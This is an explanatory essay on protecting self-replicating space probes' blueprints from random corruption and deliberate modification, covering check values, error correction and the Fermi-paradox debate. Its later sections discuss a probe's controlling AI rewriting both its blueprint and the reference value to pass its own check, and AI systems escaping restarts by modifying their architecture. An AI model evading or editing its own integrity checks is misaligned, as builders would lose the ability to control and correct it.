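# Detecting random corruption and deliberate modification in the blueprints of self-replicating probes

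## Replicator blueprints and the checks made on them

A self-replicating probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that travels to another planetary system, gathers raw material there and builds copies of itself, which travel on and do the same. In the usual design, the probe carries a *blueprint*, a complete digital description of the offspring it will build, including their software. Each offspring also gets a copy of the blueprint so that it can build its own offspring.

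*Random corruption* is a change in the copied blueprint that no one chose, caused for example by radiation damage to the memory that holds it or by an error in the copying equipment. *Deliberate modification* is a change that an intelligent agent makes on purpose. The agent could be an outsider, one of the builders, or the probe itself. *Self-redesign* is deliberate modification by the probe's own controlling intelligence. An engineer who wants distant generations to match the first one, or to differ only in approved ways, has to ensure that each copy is checked before a probe builds offspring from it. The right check depends on which of these changes it has to catch.

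### Why offspring inherit a changed description

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s. An obvious objection was that a machine containing a full description of itself must also contain a description of that description, and so on without end, because the description is part of the machine. Sipper and Reggia, in *Scientific American* (2001), compare this to an architect drawing a perfect plan of the architect's own studio. The plan is in the studio, so it must include a drawing of itself, and any finite drawing leaves a blank space where the plan should be.

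Von Neumann solved this problem by using the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a document to copy. In the studio example, the plan includes a photocopier. The construction crew builds the studio and the photocopier, then copies the plan and leaves the copy in the new studio, so the plan doesn't have to contain a drawing of itself.

Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the printed form of a 1948 lecture, does this with three machines. Machine A builds anything whose description it receives. Machine B copies descriptions, and von Neumann thought of it as nothing subtler than a device that reads one punched tape and punches another to match. Machine C runs the other two in order: it has A build the new machine, has B copy the description, inserts the copy into the new machine, and lets the new machine go. Now write I(X) for the description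 of a machine X, and give the trio its own description. The parent is then

(A + B + C) + I(A + B + C)

and so is the offspring. The argument isn't circular, because A, B and C all exist before anyone writes the description of them. It also runs on a computer: Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) presents a slightly simplified version that uses its tape in both ways.

When A builds, it decodes the description, turning symbols into parts and actions. When B copies, it reproduces the symbols without interpreting them, a point central to Rocha's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (2025). B therefore copies mistakes along with everything else. (Living cells also use DNA in both ways, decoding it to make proteins and duplicating it for their descendants.) Rocha also notes that offspring inherit changes to the description but not changes to the machine. If a passing pebble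 knocks off a probe's antenna, the probe still builds offspring with antennas, but if the antenna is lost from its blueprint, its offspring and their descendants will lack one.

The harm a change does depends on where in the blueprint it falls. A replicator can also carry further machinery, F, that plays no part in copying. In a probe this would be the engines, the instruments and much of the software. Von Neumann expected most alterations to be lethal, and damage to the description of A, B or C will usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce. A change to the description of F turns F into F′ and leaves reproduction intact. This is worse for the engineer, because a probe that can't reproduce is a single loss, while a probe with F′ passes the change on to its descendants.

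There is a delay, too. Suppose B slips while copying. A has already built the offspring's body from the parent's good description, so the body is fine, but the offspring carries a bad description:

(A + B + C + F) + I(A + B + C + F′)

Even a complete inspection of this offspring's hardware would find nothing wrong, because the fault first appears in the hardware of the next generation, and then in every generation after that. Catching it in time requires checking the blueprint file.

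None of this was an oversight by von Neumann. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that he wanted machines that could evolve into more complicated ones, which need descriptions that can change and still work. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of simulated replicators, uses "self-replication" for making identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copying with heritable variation. In those terms, the probe's engineer wants self-replication but is using a design meant for self-reproduction. Freitas and Merkle think a designer can leave out the ability to evolve by replacing the universal builder with a simpler, less capable machine. That would help against random corruption if most random changes broke such a machine. It would help much less against deliberate modification, because an editor can choose a change that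 works.

Von Neumann's basic machine also has no self-maintenance system and would be very susceptible to damage from outside, according to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines. In particular, it does not compare the new description with the old one, so the engineer has to add that step.

### One replication with a check in it

*Theoretical Background*, a chapter of NASA's study of self-replicating systems for space, describes a parent that builds a body with a blank memory, copies its own memory tape into it, and activates the offspring as the last instruction on the tape. A check could go just before activation. But by then the parent has already spent the time and material on a body, so it makes more sense to copy and check first:

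1. The parent reads the blueprint from its own memory.
2. It writes a copy into a second memory, the one the offspring will carry.
3. It computes a *check value* from the copy. This is a short number that depends on the copy's contents, so that a later change to the contents will usually change the number.
4. It compares the result with a *reference value*, a trusted check value that someone computed earlier from a blueprint they had reason to believe in.
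5. If the two numbers match, the parent builds the offspring from the checked copy, installs that copy in it and switches it on. If they differ, the parent refuses to build, and may go back to step 1 and try again.

Building from the checked copy also removes the one-generation delay, because the offspring's body and blueprint come from the same file. Even if that file has no errors, the offspring can have defects, because the parent can misread an instruction or make a bad weld after the check.

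Steps like these are routine on Earth. In *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) list checking programs at startup and checking software updates among the ordinary uses of check values. They advise engineers to treat loading a program from permanent memory into working memory, the closest equivalent of steps 1 and 2, as three separate hazards (the stored program, the transfer, and the program in working memory), because each can go wrong in its own way. They also suggest checking the stored program before transferring it, so that transfer errors aren't added to existing damage. A probe could do the same with an extra check between steps 1 and 2.

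When something goes wrong, there are three possible results. The check may catch a changed copy, and the parent rejects it. The check may miss a changed copy, called an *escape*, and the parent builds from it. Or the parent may reject a good copy. This can happen because the reference value is also stored in memory, where radiation can damage it as easily as it damages the blueprint. The comparison circuit can also fail, and Koopman and colleagues recommend testing such circuits regularly because nobody can guarantee that they will keep working.

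Rejecting a good copy once means some delay and another attempt, whereas an altered copy that passes the check may affect every descendant. But if the parent's reference value is permanently damaged, the parent will reject every copy it makes from then on, and its line will end even though its blueprint is intact.

### What the check values are

A *bit* is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and a blueprint is a very long row of them. The *bit error rate* is the fraction of bits that are wrong, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ means one wrong bit in 100,000. Koopman and colleagues prefer the word "ratio", since the number has no unit of time. A probe engineer needs both a ratio, the number of wrong bits per bit copied, and a rate over time, the number of wrong bits per bit per century in storage.

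The simplest check value is a *parity bit*, which is 1 if the data contain an odd number of ones and 0 if an even number. For example, the four-bit blueprint 1011 has three ones, so its reference value is 1.

- Damage flips the third bit, giving 1001. That has two ones, so the parity is now 0, the comparison fails, and the parent refuses the copy.
- Damage flips the second bit as well, giving 1101. That has three ones again, so the parity is 1 and the changed copy escapes.
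- Damage leaves the blueprint alone and flips the stored reference value from 1 to 0. The parent refuses a good copy.

Parity misses any even number of flips, so one parity bit is not enough to protect a blueprint. Practical check values are longer and mix the data more thoroughly. A *checksum* is the result of cutting the data into pieces and adding them up. (Many engineers use the word for any check value, but the narrow sense is more useful when comparing methods.) A *cyclic redundancy check*, or CRC, is the remainder from dividing the data by a fixed pattern, using a kind of long division. According to the *cyclic redundancy check* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CRCs are used where one expects accidental changes, and a CRC is not a cryptographic hash.

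A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns data of any length into an output of fixed length, called the *digest*. Nobody should be able to find different data with the same digest, even by trying hard. NIST's glossary also calls the digest a "hash value". A digest is a check value like the others, and the parent would compare it in the same way in step 4, but it is harder to match on purpose.

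Like machine B, all of these methods work on bits without regard to their meaning. A failed comparison shows that the copy differs from the trusted blueprint, but not whether the difference would ruin an engine, harmlessly change a comment, or improve the design.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Correcting an error takes more stored information than detecting one, because the corrector must identify the wrong bits and restore them, not just establish that something in the copy is wrong. The crudest method is to store every bit three times and take the majority value. A 1 is stored as 111, and if damage changes it to 101, the majority is still 1. If damage flips two of the three bits, giving 001, the majority is 0, and the corrector puts a wrong bit into the blueprint without raising an alarm. Better codes need much less storage, but each has a limit beyond which it may either fail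 to correct the data or "correct" it into something false.

Correction therefore normally runs first, and the check value then tests for any remaining errors. This order matters for a long file. Koopman and colleagues observe that a system that only detects errors, and discards whatever fails, is useless unless errors are rare enough for most messages to arrive intact. For 1,000-bit messages, the error rate must be well below one in 1,000 bits. By the same reasoning, a billion-bit blueprint would need a rate well below one in a billion when checked, or the parent would reject nearly every copy it made. Correcting errors first could bring the rate down that far.

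Error correction also changes the kind of error that remains. Predictions of a CRC's performance usually assume that bits flip individually and independently, but Koopman and colleagues caution that complicated processing between the damage and the check can invalidate that assumption. Error correction is such processing, because when a strong code fails to correct scattered single-bit errors, it may leave a whole block wrong.

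Error correction does very little to prevent deliberate modification. If someone changes only two or three bits, the corrector will undo the change as it would random damage. Anyone more careful will also recompute the redundant data to match the modified blueprint, so the corrector will find no errors.

### An accident cannot aim at the check

Check values protect less well against deliberate modification than against random corruption, because a deliberate change can be carefully designed to pass them. Corruption caused by a cosmic ray passes a parity check, a CRC or any other check only by chance, and the engineer can calculate that chance and choose a check that makes it as small as the mission needs.

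An editor who knows how parity works can change a blueprint and still pass the check. Suppose the editor wants the third bit of 1011 to be 0. That change alone gives 1001, which fails, so the editor also flips a bit that doesn't matter, perhaps in an unused part of the file. If the second bit will do, the result is 1101, which passes every time. Random corruption would produce the same string only if it happened to flip both of those bits.

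Longer checks of the same family can be defeated in the same way, with more arithmetic. CRC-32, a very common CRC, produces a 32-bit check value. *The CRC-32 Checksum (crc32)*, a section of the internet specification RFC 1510, says that an attacker might be able to construct a different message that satisfies the check, and recommends against using it there. Lengthening a CRC makes random corruption less likely to go undetected, but it barely slows down somebody who is deliberately computing a message that passes.

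A cryptographic hash prevents this because the editor has no practical way to find the compensating bits. However, an editor who can overwrite the reference value can still change the blueprint, compute a new digest from the altered version, and replace the old digest with it. Step 4 then finds a match because both digests come from the altered blueprint. This is a particular problem for probes that redesign themselves, since the intelligence that wants the change may also run the comparison.

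## How far accidental copying errors threaten a line of probes

Physicists and astronomers have argued about miscopied probes since around 1980, mostly while discussing the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, although the galaxy is old enough for one to have spread across it. Self-replicating probes make this harder to explain, because a civilization would only have to build the first few. Some writers argue in response that copying errors would make the probes too dangerous to launch or keep them from getting far.

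### The dispute over mutant probes

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that there are no probes in the solar system because there is nobody else in the galaxy to send them. Tipler (1981), in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan translation of a 1980 paper, considers whether a civilization might decide against using probes for fear of losing control of them. Imperfect copying might leave out the program that keeps a probe obedient. Tipler gives three answers. The builders could tie that program so closely into the rest that reproduction fails whenever the program does. They could have the probes found colonies of the builders' own species, which would destroy any disobedient probes. Or they could let those probes go free, on the grounds that a machine with human-level intelligence has a right to freedom. Only the first answer concerns blueprint design, and Tipler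 doesn't describe a mechanism for it.

Readers objected to a shorter version of the argument. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters in Physics Today from March 1982, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that no template guarantees perfect copying and that cosmic rays would keep altering the probes. He expected a careful society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that probes need some rule that stops them from taking each other apart, and that sooner or later the rule would break down in one of them. That probe would then use its relatives as a rich and convenient source of raw material.

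Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known case against the probes in 1983. According to Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), they feared that a mutation might lead probes to destroy their makers' home world, or to reproduce until they had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. They argued that a wise civilization would therefore never build them. Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives their estimate as about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which requires the number of probes to only slightly more than double each generation. Part of the disagreement is about speed, since Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did, according to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight.

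In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand predicted a less dramatic failure, which Wiley also reports. Mutant probes would stop exploring and prey on normal ones, perhaps forming a food web, and the expansion would stall. Wiley replies that the predators couldn't catch enough prey. One probe can't easily catch another between the stars, and a predator that stops in a planetary system to build offspring loses as much time as its prey did. Predators that arise behind the frontier therefore stay behind it. Ellery adds that in the standard predator-prey equations, populations rise and fall in cycles rather than dying out. If these replies are right, probes would still explore the galaxy. But Wiley and Ellery both assume that mutants will arise, so their replies don't help an engineer who wants distant probes to match the first one.

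These feared mutants differ in how much has to go wrong. A probe that hunts others across a planetary system needs new sensors, tactics and tools, which a few random bit flips won't supply. The Nadjs' cannibal can already mine and refine metal, so it only has to lose the rule that other probes are off limits, since they are the best source of metal nearby. Tipler's stray has also only lost a program. Unlimited reproduction might take even less, perhaps a single flipped bit. Suppose the software stores the permitted number of offspring in eight bits, as 00000010, which is 2. Flipping the first bit gives 10000010, which is 130, so a probe that otherwise works perfectly builds 65 times as many offspring as its designers intended.

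### Comparing the galaxy with a human body

Wiley thinks the danger is small and compares it with cancer. If probes replicate about once per star, exploring the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that even without help from engineering, the risk of a "cancer" among all the probes in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk.

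The conclusion follows only if a probe replication is no more likely to go badly wrong than a cell division. Let *N* be the number of replications and *p* the chance that any one of them starts a runaway line. The expected number of runaways is *N* × *p*, and *p* has three parts:

*p* = *c* × *h* × *m*

Here *c* is the chance that a copy contains any change, *h* is the fraction of changed copies that would start a runaway line, and *m* is the chance that the defences miss such a copy. Wiley compares *N* for cells and probes and assumes that *p* is the same for both.

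Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that people get one cancer per lifetime on average. Then *p* for a cell division is 10⁻¹⁶. If probes had the same *p*, the expected number of runaways in the galaxy would be 0.00001, which is Wiley's result. But if *p* for a probe were 10⁻¹¹, the expected number would be one, and a single runaway might be enough to ruin the galaxy.

Some real error rates show how demanding 10⁻¹⁶ is. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a plan for keeping self-replicating machines on the Moon under control, write that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in 10⁹ and that one in 10¹⁵ would be desirable. For a blueprint of a billion bits, these rates and one in between give the following:

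| Wrong bits per bit copied | Copies with at least one wrong bit | Changed copies among 10¹¹ | Largest *h* × *m* that keeps *p* at 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 63% | 63 billion | about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 100 million | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even at the best of these rates, the probes make 100,000 changed copies on their way across the galaxy. For the probes to match a human cell, at most one changed copy in ten billion can be both dangerous and missed. A good check can make *m* very small, but nobody knows *h*, because no probe exists to measure it on.

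There are other reasons to doubt that *p* carries over from cells to probes. Most cancers need several mutations to build up in one line of cells, whereas a single flipped bit might remove a probe's limit on offspring. Cancers normally die with the patient, but nothing comparable stops a runaway line of probes. Natural selection also had a very long time to improve the body's defences, as animals with worse ones left fewer descendants, whereas probe engineers can't refine theirs through repeated failures on the scale of a galaxy.

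Wiley replies to this last point that engineers have foresight, which evolution lacks, and should do at least as well. Wiley's example is computer memory. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit as a tiny charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep refilling it, yet undetected errors are rare among all the world's computers. That is good evidence that engineers can make *c* and *m* small. It is weaker evidence for a probe that has to maintain its own memory for thousands of years, with nobody to replace a bad chip.

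The number of replications also doesn't show how errors accumulate. In Tipler's faster scenario, probes travel at 5% of the speed of light between stars five light-years apart and take 100 years to reproduce. Each generation lasts 200 years, and filling the galaxy takes 4 million years, so a probe on the far side has about 20,000 ancestors and inherits any uncaught change in their blueprints. Without checks, an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ would leave about 2% of the probes on the far side with a changed blueprint. At one in 10¹², the average probe there would have about 20 wrong bits. Checking each copy against the original prevents this accumulation, except for the few changes the check misses.

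### Why most random changes break a machine

A single copying error could be harmful, but a line of probes that can evolve is more dangerous. Freitas and Merkle list three conditions for evolution: *multiplication* (things make more of their own kind), *heredity* (offspring resemble their parents) and *variability* (the resemblance is imperfect). If some of the inherited differences affect survival or reproduction, natural selection follows. It would tend to favour probes that have lost a limit on their reproduction, because they leave more descendants than probes that still have it.

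Probes need multiplication and heredity, so the engineer has to work on variability, either by preventing changed copies or by making sure they don't work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that changed copies of machines already don't work. Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution*, a short comment on Drexler's paper, explains that organic systems tolerate small changes made one at a time, while mechanical systems usually need several matching changes at once. For example, a wider pipe is useless unless the fittings, valves and supports change too, and random errors are very unlikely to change them all together. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's conclusion that a self-replicating system made of nanomachines need not be able to evolve, and that making one able to evolve would be a separate and difficult goal.

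Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Freitas and Merkle also quote, reaches a similar view by comparing how organisms and human designs come about. Organisms evolved through small mutations, each of which had to leave a working organism, so other working designs tend to be only a small change away. Human designers make larger leaps, and their designs contain precise patterns that break easily. A random bit flip in such a design is unlikely to produce another working design, let alone a better one.

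Yudkowsky doesn't think a designer should take this on trust, and asks whether anyone has audited the design against the mutations that are likely to happen. An audit of single-bit flips is conceivable, because a billion-bit blueprint has only a billion of them and a computer could simulate the most worrying ones. But there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to flip two bits, too many for any audit to check each one.

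The Foresight Institute comment identifies a gap in Drexler's argument. Mutations change the genome, which for a probe is the blueprint, so a probe's ability to evolve depends on how close together workable blueprints are, even if the finished machines differ greatly. If the blueprint is a highly compressed string of bits, one flip might change the pipe, the fittings, the valves and the supports together, and the wider pipe would still fit. Engineers already do this deliberately with many design programs, which store a pipe's diameter as one number and calculate every matching part from it.

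How the builders write the blueprint affects how often a random change survives. Von Neumann preferred a list of construction steps to a description of the parts and how they fit together. Freitas and Merkle explain that a change to an early step can alter the whole machine, while a change to a late one makes a fine adjustment, and this range of effects is useful for evolution. Someone who wants to prevent evolution should instead describe the parts directly. Ellery and Eiben also recommend direct descriptions, because mutations break them much more easily than descriptions that work like biological growth. They also cite experiments in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and mutate. Some of these programs could replicate but not evolve, which can happen when every possible mutation stops the copying.

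So a brittle replicator is possible, at least in software, but a machine isn't brittle just because people designed it. The argument is most convincing for hardware whose parts have to fit each other and weakest for single numbers in the software, like the permitted number of offspring, where almost any value gives a working probe. Those numbers include many of the limits whose loss Sagan and Newman feared. Careful design can reduce *h*, but the engineer still needs another way to stop changes that leave the probe working.

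### Making every change fatal

A check value can make even a harmless change fatal. Freitas and Merkle suggest building a checksum into the replication program to act as an activation key. If the key is wrong, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. Wiley, summarizing Tipler's view that mutated probes could be stillborn, adds in brackets that "a simple checksum might suffice". None of them specifies the kind of check, and Tipler's paper doesn't mention a check at all. Unlike natural brittleness, a check also stops changes that leave the probe working, such as the bit flip that raises the number of offspring from 2 to 130.

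Freitas and Merkle offer a parallel in *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism that deletes up to 15% of the DNA in its working nucleus by a process that can recognize and remove foreign genes. The parallel is loose because the cell cuts out the foreign genes and carries on, whereas a probe with a wrong key doesn't reproduce.

Damage to the checking program, which is part of the probe's software, is more serious than most other damage. If a copying error spoils the program in a new copy, the parent's own working check should reject that copy. But radiation could disable the program in a probe that is already running. That probe will accept any copy it makes, including copies of its own damaged software, and its descendants will accumulate errors at the copying equipment's full error rate. A designer could make this less likely by scrambling the construction instructions and using the correct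 check value as the key to unscramble them. A stray bit flip could then no longer bypass the test, because there would be no separate yes-or-no step. This would also be one way to implement Tipler's proposal that reproduction should fail whenever the controlling program does.

Ellery and Eiben rely on several layers of error correction. The machine would hold perhaps five copies of its "genes" and take a majority vote, an arrangement they borrow from the Space Shuttle's five computers. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which survives extreme radiation, similarly keeps four to ten copies of its genome. Further layers would use codes that spacecraft already use for their radio links. In one standard arrangement, a Reed–Solomon code adds 32 bytes to every 223 bytes of data, so it can repair up to 16 wrong bytes in each block. A second code then protects the result, and engineers can add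 more layers until the error rate is as low as they want, though each layer takes more memory.

Ellery and Eiben expect the resources needed for protection to be manageable, because they grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. A probe needs only a low enough error rate, which answers the Nadjs' argument that a perfectly reliable system would need infinite energy. Ellery and Eiben's target of 10⁻¹⁵ allows for a population of a million machines. The equivalent target for 10¹¹ probes is 10⁻²⁰, and if their rule holds that far down, reaching it would take only about a third more protection.

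Their plan also limits the number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how many times a human cell can divide. This works well in their lunar example, where each machine builds two offspring per generation and a counter could stop the population at about two million after 13 generations. The limit is less suitable for interstellar probes, because crossing the galaxy in five-light-year hops takes about 20,000 generations and Sagan and Newman's catastrophe needs only 150. A limit low enough to prevent the catastrophe would also stop the exploration, unless each probe travelled many hundreds of light-years before reproducing. The counter also has to change in every generation, so the builders must keep it outside the part of the blueprint that the check covers and protect it separately.

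The plan's last defence is to withhold materials. The lunar machines would depend on salt from Earth and on a few metals from a central supply on the Moon, and their owners could cut off either one. This defence wouldn't work on interstellar probes, which have to use whatever materials they find.

Ellery and Eiben accept that, on one reading of their scheme, error correction has slowed evolution but not halted it, and copying errors will eventually appear if the population outgrows its generation limit. They also warn that partial control may be worse than none, because it gives an illusion of control. Ellery is more confident in a 2025 paper, which states that layers of error correction and a generation limit can prevent the mutations that would make probes diverge, and cites extinctions in nature as evidence that replication can be stopped. The paper provides no new measurements to justify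 the extra confidence. The case for error correction is still strong as long as the target is a chosen error rate and not zero.

### Errors that leave the blueprint intact

A line of probes can deteriorate even when the blueprint is perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, starts from an old worry about living cells. Cells build proteins with large molecular machines called ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins, so ribosomes help to build the next ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which is called an *error catastrophe*. Above a certain accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level instead, and living cells normally operate in that range.

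Probes also use machines to build machines. A slightly inaccurate cutting tool makes slightly inaccurate parts for the next cutting tool, and the same goes for welding, soldering and weighing. Kowald writes that this decline happens "without a single bit being changed" in the probe's computers.

Kowald illustrates this with a simple model. A probe's condition after *n* generations is

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

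where *q* is the fraction of its function that survives each replication. Worse probes take longer to reproduce:

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d)

Here *T* is the replication time, *S*_d is the condition at which replication fails completely, and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes a loss of 5% per generation, failure at 10% of full function, and a first replication time of 500 years, which makes *k* 425. The line dies out after 45 generations, so if the stars are five light-years apart, it never gets past 225 light-years. Probes travelling at 1% of the speed of light take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light-years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100.

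In this model, any *q* below 1 eventually leads to zero, and the 5% is only an illustration. To last for 20,000 generations under the same rules, a line would have to lose no more than about 0.01% per generation. Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid the problem entirely, as cells do, but doubts that they would bother, because more accurate manufacturing takes more time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would rather have quick results from nearby stars. That may explain why we see no probes, but it doesn't apply to a civilization that wants its distant probes to match the first.

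Some hardware faults could be inherited without making the whole machine worse. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who imagines a construction error in a robot arm that makes the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compares this to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without any change to the DNA. Because such a fault is heritable, natural selection could act on it even if every probe had an identical blueprint.

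No check on the file can find these faults. A probe can have the correct digest and badly worn tools, and its line will pass every comparison until a generation can't build anything. Kowald assumes that the blueprint is intact throughout, so genetic integrity, meaning error correction and generation limits, doesn't eliminate the catastrophe he describes, although Ellery wrote in 2025 that it does. Ellery also suggested precise measurement and calibration in every generation, which does address the problem. The parent would measure each finished part against the dimensions in the blueprint. Its measuring instruments would need a standard that it didn't inherit, because rulers copied from other rulers also drift. The wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom would work, because it is the same in every generation.

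Worn hardware can also damage the blueprint. The parent's tools build the offspring's memory, copying equipment and comparison circuits, so if the tools get worse, later generations may make more copying errors and be worse at detecting them. A check strong enough for the first probe's error rate could be too weak for the thousandth's, so the engineer should choose one that suits the worst hardware still allowed to reproduce.

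## Who would change a blueprint on purpose

Better codes and more spare copies can make accidental changes as rare as the engineer likes, but they don't stop someone from changing the blueprint on purpose. The damage that person can do depends on which copies of the blueprint they can change and whether they can also change the reference value.

### Four possible editors

A builder who alters the original blueprint can affect every probe, because all later copies descend from that file. If the builder makes the change before anyone computes the reference value, he or she doesn't need to tamper with the check, because the value will match the altered blueprint. Every probe's check will then reject any copy that lacks the change. A builder who makes the change later must also replace the reference value, which is easy if one office keeps it and hard if several people hold their own copies.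 Either way, the best chance of catching the change is before launch, when other builders can still read the design.

A rival might break into a probe by radio, but could change only what the probe lets a remote sender change. A probe that accepts software updates from home is therefore more exposed than one that accepts nothing by radio. The reference value is safe from this attack if the update system can't write to the memory that holds it. A rival who captures the probe can do much more, including rewriting every memory on board and replacing the comparison circuit. But the reference values in other probes, light-years away, would be unchanged, so those probes would reject an altered blueprint from the captured one. Nothing in the original blueprint can stop the rival from taking the design home and building probes from an altered version that leaves out the check.

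Tipler's plan to have colonies destroy disobedient probes works only while the colonies stay loyal. A settlement that breaks with its founders has its own engineers and factories, and probably legitimate access to the probes, since somebody has to maintain them locally. It can openly write a new blueprint and compute a new reference value for it. If the settlement is 1,000 light-years from the founders, the news takes 1,000 years to reach them and their reply takes another 1,000. At Tipler's pace of 200 years per generation, the settlement could send out ten generations of altered probes before that reply arrives.

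The last editor is the probe's own controlling intelligence. It reads the blueprint, runs the copying equipment and, in the simplest design, computes the check value and compares it with the reference value. It can therefore change both the blueprint and the reference value, unless the builders have stored the reference value where the intelligence can't overwrite it.

It is also the only editor present at every replication. If each probe had a one in 10,000 chance of redesigning its offspring, about 86% of the probes on the far side of the galaxy would have at least one redesign in their ancestry after the 20,000 generations it takes to cross. That calculation treats the probes' decisions as independent, like bit flips, which is probably wrong because probes with the same mind will tend to reach the same conclusion in the same situation. Redesigns might therefore be extremely rare, or they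 might happen in thousands of planetary systems for the same reason. In the second case, a majority vote among several copies of the mind wouldn't help much, because the copies would agree.

### Why error correction leaves intelligent action as the main threat

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed argument for worrying about deliberate changes more than accidental ones. They ask whether an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person) could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution would store its goals as digital data, so it would have much the same problem as a line of probes.

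Their argument begins with small hardware errors, which a majority vote among several copies can nearly eliminate, as in Ellery and Eiben's plan. If each copy of a bit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a vote among three copies goes wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million. More efficient codes multiply the storage by only a small constant factor, however low the target error rate. To keep errors from building up during a calculation, the institution can run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A probe could protect its copying and comparing in the same way.

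These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits together. Finnveden and colleagues therefore add a second layer: keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that are lost. Large accidents are rare, and people or machines usually notice them, so only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy all the copies.

They expect the same reasoning to hold in space. Civilizations that settle distant stars can't easily communicate, but each could keep the original values if its copy of them is stable. If two branches met again, rules fixed at the start could settle any differences. They also cite a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson as an alternative, in which colonists vary a good deal and selection acts on the differences.

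The argument is even stronger for probes in one way, because no natural catastrophe could strike thousands of planetary systems at once, which leaves intelligent action as the only exception. It is weaker in another way, because a probe that loses its blueprint may have to wait years for its nearest neighbour to send a replacement.

Critics object that error correction works only at the level of bits, and a system can change at other levels while every bit stays correct. Kowald's worn tools are one example, and a mind that learns is another. *AGI and Lock-in* agrees that error correction doesn't protect against changes "that arise from correct processing of data." If a probe's goals were stored in a separate file, the engineer could protect that file like the rest of the blueprint. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's are too, learning about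 a new planet could shift them. Concepts can also change meaning. For example, a probe ordered to leave living things alone may find something that its builders would have struggled to classify as living or not.

Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could probably still eliminate such drift. It could wake an unaltered copy of the original mind and ask for its judgment on difficult decisions. To guard against a slanted briefing, it could wake several copies and give them the facts in different orders. It could also reset its working minds often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. A probe could carry its original mind in storage. However, the mind in charge would decide when to wake the original and what to tell it, and nobody else would be within light-years to object. Finnveden and colleagues are also more confident that information can last than that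 goals can.

Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of permanent bad outcomes from AI, agrees that error correction could make digital systems extremely stable, and looks for ways to prevent that stability. One of its ideas is to build in regular restarts that force the system to give up control. The group admits that this fails if the system is sophisticated enough to modify its own architecture. Any limit inside a probe has the same weakness if the probe can edit it, including a cap on its generations or a check on its blueprint.

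None of these objections shows that random corruption is the bigger problem. They assume that stored data can last and give reasons to doubt that goals will, which adds to the concern about the probe's own mind. Ranking deliberate modification above random corruption assumes that the builders install good error correction and that later generations can still manufacture hardware accurate enough to run it. In a line of probes with poor memory and no error correction, random corruption would be the bigger problem.

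### Whether brilliant probes would catch the problem

Wiley, who is more optimistic about intelligent probes, describes three ways a probe "cancer" could begin: a malevolent civilization releases one deliberately, a civilization slightly more advanced than ours recklessly builds a crude replicator, or a very advanced civilization builds a highly intelligent probe for peaceful exploration. Wiley drops the malevolent civilization because neither side in the debate had it in mind. That is reasonable when the question is whether peaceful explorers would dare to use probes, but an engineer choosing a check can't leave out hostile builders for the same reason.

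Wiley expects the brilliant probe's mind to be at least as good as a human's and probably far better, so that it "should easily recognize when one of its offspring is severely and harmfully abnormal." Wiley accuses sceptics of a *biological bias*, meaning that they say they accept machine intelligence but then imagine machines too stupid to notice a disaster. As a test for this bias, Wiley suggests that if we can't imagine something happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it to happen to probes either.

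A mind that understands the whole design would notice if accidental damage had removed the limit on an offspring's reproduction, even if the file had passed its check. But to recognize a harmful change, the mind must know what each part of the blueprint does and what would happen if it were different, which is most of what it needs to make changes of its own.

The probe also has to decide what counts as abnormal, and it will use its own standards. If it has come to believe that its mission is pointless, it may judge an offspring that still believes in the mission to be defective.

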